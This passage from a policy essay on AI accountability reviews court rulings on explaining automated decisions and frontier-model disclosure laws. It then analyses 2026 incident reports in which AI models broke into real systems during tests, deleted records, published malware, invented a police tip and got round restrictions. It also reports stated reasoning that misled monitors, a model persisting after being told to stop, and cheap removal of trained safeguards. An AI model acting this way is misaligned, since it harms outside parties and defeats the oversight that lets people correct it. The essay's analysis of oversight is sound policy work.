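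A driver who got an explanation still had to show that Uber's suspicion was wrong and get his account restored. The cases about prices and ride allocation had a broader purpose, because drivers could compare the answers they received and look for patterns none of them could see alone.

### What the claimants gained

| Dispute | What they could not see | Who held the information | Explanation | Individual correction | Use of the system |
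|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | SAS's code and detailed method, and most of the data | SAS, but not the school district | None | None announced | Ended for dismissals unless teachers can test their scores |
| Loomis | The weights behind the scores | Northpointe | None | None | Continued, with restrictions and warnings |
| SyRI | The risk model and its indicators | The government | None | Not at issue | Ended |
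| Uber and Ola | Reasons for deactivations, and how the companies scored drivers, set prices and allocated rides | The companies | Ordered; one of three sufficient by October 2023 | Reinstatement ordered in the 2021 default judgment | Continued |

The result often depended on how much the organisation had relied on the system. Houston's school district argued that a hearing officer could ignore a teacher's score. Smith did not believe this, because the district had an official target for removing low scorers and had cited scores as a reason for dismissal in letters to some teachers. Uber's claim about human review failed for a similar reason. In Wisconsin, the justices accepted the trial judge's statement that COMPAS had made no difference. Records are better evidence than such statements, so a regulator could require an organisation to log how often its staff disagree with a system. The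 regulator could then treat a rate near zero as a sign that the system makes the decisions.

Stopping the use of a system protects everyone it would have assessed, including people who would never have sued. But the people it has already assessed still get no explanation or correction, and its replacement may be no better. An explanation helps one person at a time, and Uber's drivers had to litigate for years to get one.

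### When the operator has no explanation to give

In all four disputes, someone could have explained much more about how the system worked. Houston's school district could not explain its teachers' scores, but only because SAS would not share its method. The Dutch government kept its own model secret. These were mostly disputes about openness, and a disclosure order could in principle have resolved them. The systems were fairly simple by current standards. EVAAS was a statistical comparison of test results, COMPAS drew mainly on criminal history, and SyRI, if the government described it accurately, was a decision tree.

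A bank that uses a large neural network may be unable to give a faithful reason for a decision even if it discloses everything it has. The Dutch data protection authority says in draft guidance on automated decisions that no technique yet appears to provide a sufficient explanation for opaque models, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*. A judge could fine such a bank every day, as the Amsterdam court fined Uber, and still not get a trustworthy explanation.

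Metikoš therefore wants the law to intervene earlier. In *Enabling contestation*, a 2026 thesis on AI in the courts, he argues that the right to an explanation should be a substantive requirement, so that courts would have to make a system contestable while it is being developed. He has also suggested that judges could read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring interpretable models for important decisions, which would prevent the problem wherever simple models are accurate enough.

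Under Smith's alternative approach in Houston, an organisation may not use a system to make a decision if it cannot let people test that decision. This standard does not depend on anyone understanding the model, so a bank could meet it even with a neural network by letting the applicant's expert rerun the model on corrected data. It would be harder to meet with a language model that can give a different answer each time it runs. The expert would have to run the same case many times, and if the model approved the applicant in 40 of 100 runs, the bank would have to defend a refusal that depended partly on chance.

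## Disclosure and incident reports for frontier AI models

Lawmakers have mostly asked developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to disclose how they manage risks, what their tests found and what has gone wrong. These duties rarely require anyone to explain a single output, because frontier models do thousands of different jobs and the worst harm they could cause may have nothing to do with a decision about any one person. By contrast, a court can order a bank to explain a refused loan because there is a particular applicant and a particular decision.

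### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and protect a model's parameters from theft. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they give a reason.

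Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

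New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* would override state AI laws, but it had not been enacted when AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, collected its text in July.

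### The European rules and the code of practice

The AI omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

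A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can meet the act's requirements. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, and publish summaries where necessary to reduce systemic risks. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the problem. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

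### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The one-page Accord sets out four layers of checks on developers, including outside assessments and supervision by an independent board, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody has a legal right to enforce it.

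According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the first deadline, 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent board committee should also have met by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

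| Source | What developers disclose or do | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | The public | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | The public and a new state office | Starts 1 January 2027 |
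| EU AI Act | Documentation, training data summary and serious incidents | AI Office, business customers and the public, depending on the item | In force, with time for older models |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, model reports and incident updates | Mainly the AI Office | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Internal team, outside auditor and board review | Mainly the company itself and its auditor | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December |

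### Four break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that this prompted Anthropic to check its own logs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It disclosed a fourth in a fuller report on 9 September.

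All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises where a model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but the environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's and deleted some of its records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and withdrew once it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

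### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets after mistaking them for part of a simulation. The main evidence was the models' stated reasoning, which repeatedly mentioned a simulation. In September the company wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" on that basis.

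It had since rerun the models from different points in the incidents with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding events were much more likely to identify the outputs as coming from a real system. Analysis of the model's activations weakly suggested that some of its statements did not match its internal state.

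Asking the model was less useful. Its answers were inconsistent, and they were more likely to acknowledge possible harm when it was told that no outside observer would see them.

Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they pursued the task even when this could do harm. These faults differed from model to model, which affects how to fix them. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It went ahead much less often when given more clues that the attack was unauthorised, so clearer instructions would probably have helped. They would have helped Mythos 5 less. The research model may have withdrawn only by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

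Anthropic could not find a single root cause for this kind of biased reasoning in the training of its models. The fault did not become more common as training went on, and adding exercises in aligned behaviour reduced it.

Mythos 5's stated reasoning would also have misled new automated monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the incident because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. Another set of monitors, which blocks actions while the model is running, reliably caught these behaviours. Regulators should prefer to require the second kind, since it can prevent harm and was not misled by the model's account of itself.

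### What the tests before release missed

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never given a model an exercise that had no permitted way to finish and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

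By contrast, the July review had found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. These runs involved several models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show how an average can mislead:

overall rate of harm = share of runs with dangerous conditions × rate of harm under those conditions

If dangerous conditions arise in one run in 20,000 and the model does harm in 80% of those runs, the overall rate of harm is one in 25,000. A developer could truthfully publish that rate without revealing that the model usually does harm under those conditions. Regulators should therefore ask developers to report results for each type of situation and to list the types they have not tested.

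Even the new exercise may not predict real behaviour well, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which it was.

A different tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, found problems in far fewer runs. It gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute reported this publicly on 4 August. The result is a good argument for outside testing, mainly because another tester will choose different conditions. It also shows that a safety test can cause harm, and the institute no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

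### An invented murder tip

The next disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, was published on 9 October 2026. It describes models that exploited a software flaw, worked around restrictions on data and web access, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and found that they had minimal impact.

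In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. That gap explains how the model could send the tip, but it hardly explains why the model made up a sighting.

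The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and the police first heard about it 81 days later, when Anthropic notified them on 7 October. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the date of the notification but not when Anthropic found the tip, so it is unclear how much of the 81 days, if any, was a delay in reporting. The police called the delay unacceptable. It did them little harm only because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

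A legal deadline might not have made much difference. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that takes eleven weeks to notice one can still report it on time. Laws that require reporting also need to require developers to monitor for incidents.

California's law probably did not require a report on the tip or the four break-ins, because nobody is known to have been hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the break-ins. The EU code's categories of serious harm to property and serious cybersecurity breaches come closer to what happened. Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from Anthropic's voluntary disclosures.

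### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic added tests for the behaviours it had missed and set conditions for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October the company cut off live web access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

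Cutting off the internet required no understanding of the models, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the four break-ins. This remedy is much less useful to customers, who often want an agent because it can work online. The model's own behaviour matters more to them. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the company acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

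### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

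OpenAI could make this decision without explaining the model's behaviour, because the test results were worse than its standard allowed. Such tests can justify holding back a model whose faults appear under test conditions, even if nobody knows the cause. They would not have stopped a model like Mythos 5, whose worst fault appeared in conditions that its developer had not thought to test.

Outsiders cannot tell from the decision whether OpenAI had become stricter or the model was unusually bad. They would need the pass mark, the model's results and earlier models' results on the same tests. SB 53 does not help much, because it requires a public report on a model when a developer deploys it, and OpenAI never deployed this one. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. If OpenAI had published both models' results on the same tests, outsiders could have seen what had improved.

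There is also reason not to rely on a company's judgement alone. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### What disclosure added

None of these disclosures came early enough for the affected organisations to prevent harm. But after OpenAI's report in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found the same problem. This is one of the better arguments for reporting incidents publicly. Developers train and test their models in similar ways, so they may share the same problems, and a confidential report to one authority might not have reached Anthropic.

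Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the break-ins, and this openness led to the discovery of another incident before METR had finished. While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic's staff noticed a set of runs that their first search had missed, which contained the January incident with Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

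METR can go beyond published reports by reading transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviewing employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can dispute the company's interpretation. But most of the diagnosis depended on rerunning the models and examining their activations, which readers of a public transcript cannot do.

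Disclosure also created political pressure. The White House's AI task force took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and that one of them began work on a system for giving the government early warnings. The leaders did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

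The government could be more open itself. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the voluntary framework his administration uses to review frontier models. Without it, the public cannot tell what makes a model pass or fail.

### What developers choose to report

A developer decides which tests to run, which records to search and, within the law, which results to publish. In the October report, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. Those are good reasons, but readers still have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the impact was minimal. A regulator could read the full report in confidence and say publicly whether it agrees.

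A constructed test can prove that a model is capable of a behaviour, but the developer's choice of details may determine how often the behaviour occurs and how alarming or admirable it looks. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described an Anthropic scenario in which Claude kept raising a safety concern after a fictional version of the chief executive told it to stop. The journalists questioned the company's incentives and what a deliberately designed scenario could prove.

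Voluntary reporting can also make companies that search more thoroughly for incidents look worse than those that don't. Anthropic reported more incidents because it searched more records, while a developer that searched none would have had nothing to report. An incident count is therefore nearly meaningless unless the company also discloses how many runs it examined, how it searched them and what its search could have missed.

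Quick reports may also misdiagnose the cause. Anthropic's July account was more flattering to its models than its September one, and the company blamed the difference on pressure to disclose quickly. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring the basic facts within days and the cause later. For this reason, the EU code's sequence of an initial report and regular updates is sensible.

### Publishing the weights

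Developers can avoid some of these problems by publishing a model's parameters, or weights. Outsiders can then test the model without permission, and the company cannot choose which episodes they see. Young measured how often 12 models with publicly available weights disclosed the influence of hints, and Mahale traced circuits in GPT-2 small, whose weights are also public. A downloaded copy also stays the same, so other researchers can repeat a test years later.

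Weights still leave out much of what an investigator needs, including what was in the training data and how the model behaved with customers. Someone who downloaded Mythos 5, for example, would not have found the record of its attack.

The main disadvantage of publishing weights is that nobody can recall them. OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and Anthropic could add a filter to a model running on its own servers. Once people have copied the weights, a developer can offer a safer version but cannot make them use it. The AI Act lets the Commission order the recall of a general-purpose model, but a recall would achieve little once the files are on thousands of private computers.

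Downloaded models also run without the developer's monitoring, much as the models in Anthropic's incidents ran without their usual safeguards. The new operator can add its own monitoring, but may also remove the safeguards trained into the model. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities.

The case for restricting open weights depends on how much harm they let people do beyond what other tools already allow. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to restrict open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. Models have become far more capable since then, particularly at cyberattacks, so that conclusion should be checked against new evidence. A small open model that runs on a laptop may pose little extra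 risk, and it helps researchers who cannot afford anything larger.

The slow discovery of the 2026 incidents is a strong reason to delay publishing the weights of the most capable models. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, and a developer that had published the weights in the meantime could not have taken them back. A developer could offer the model only through its own service at first, and publish the weights if no serious faults emerged. Until then, it could give outside testers the kind of access that METR and the AI Security Institute received, although a regulator should be able to choose some of the testers.
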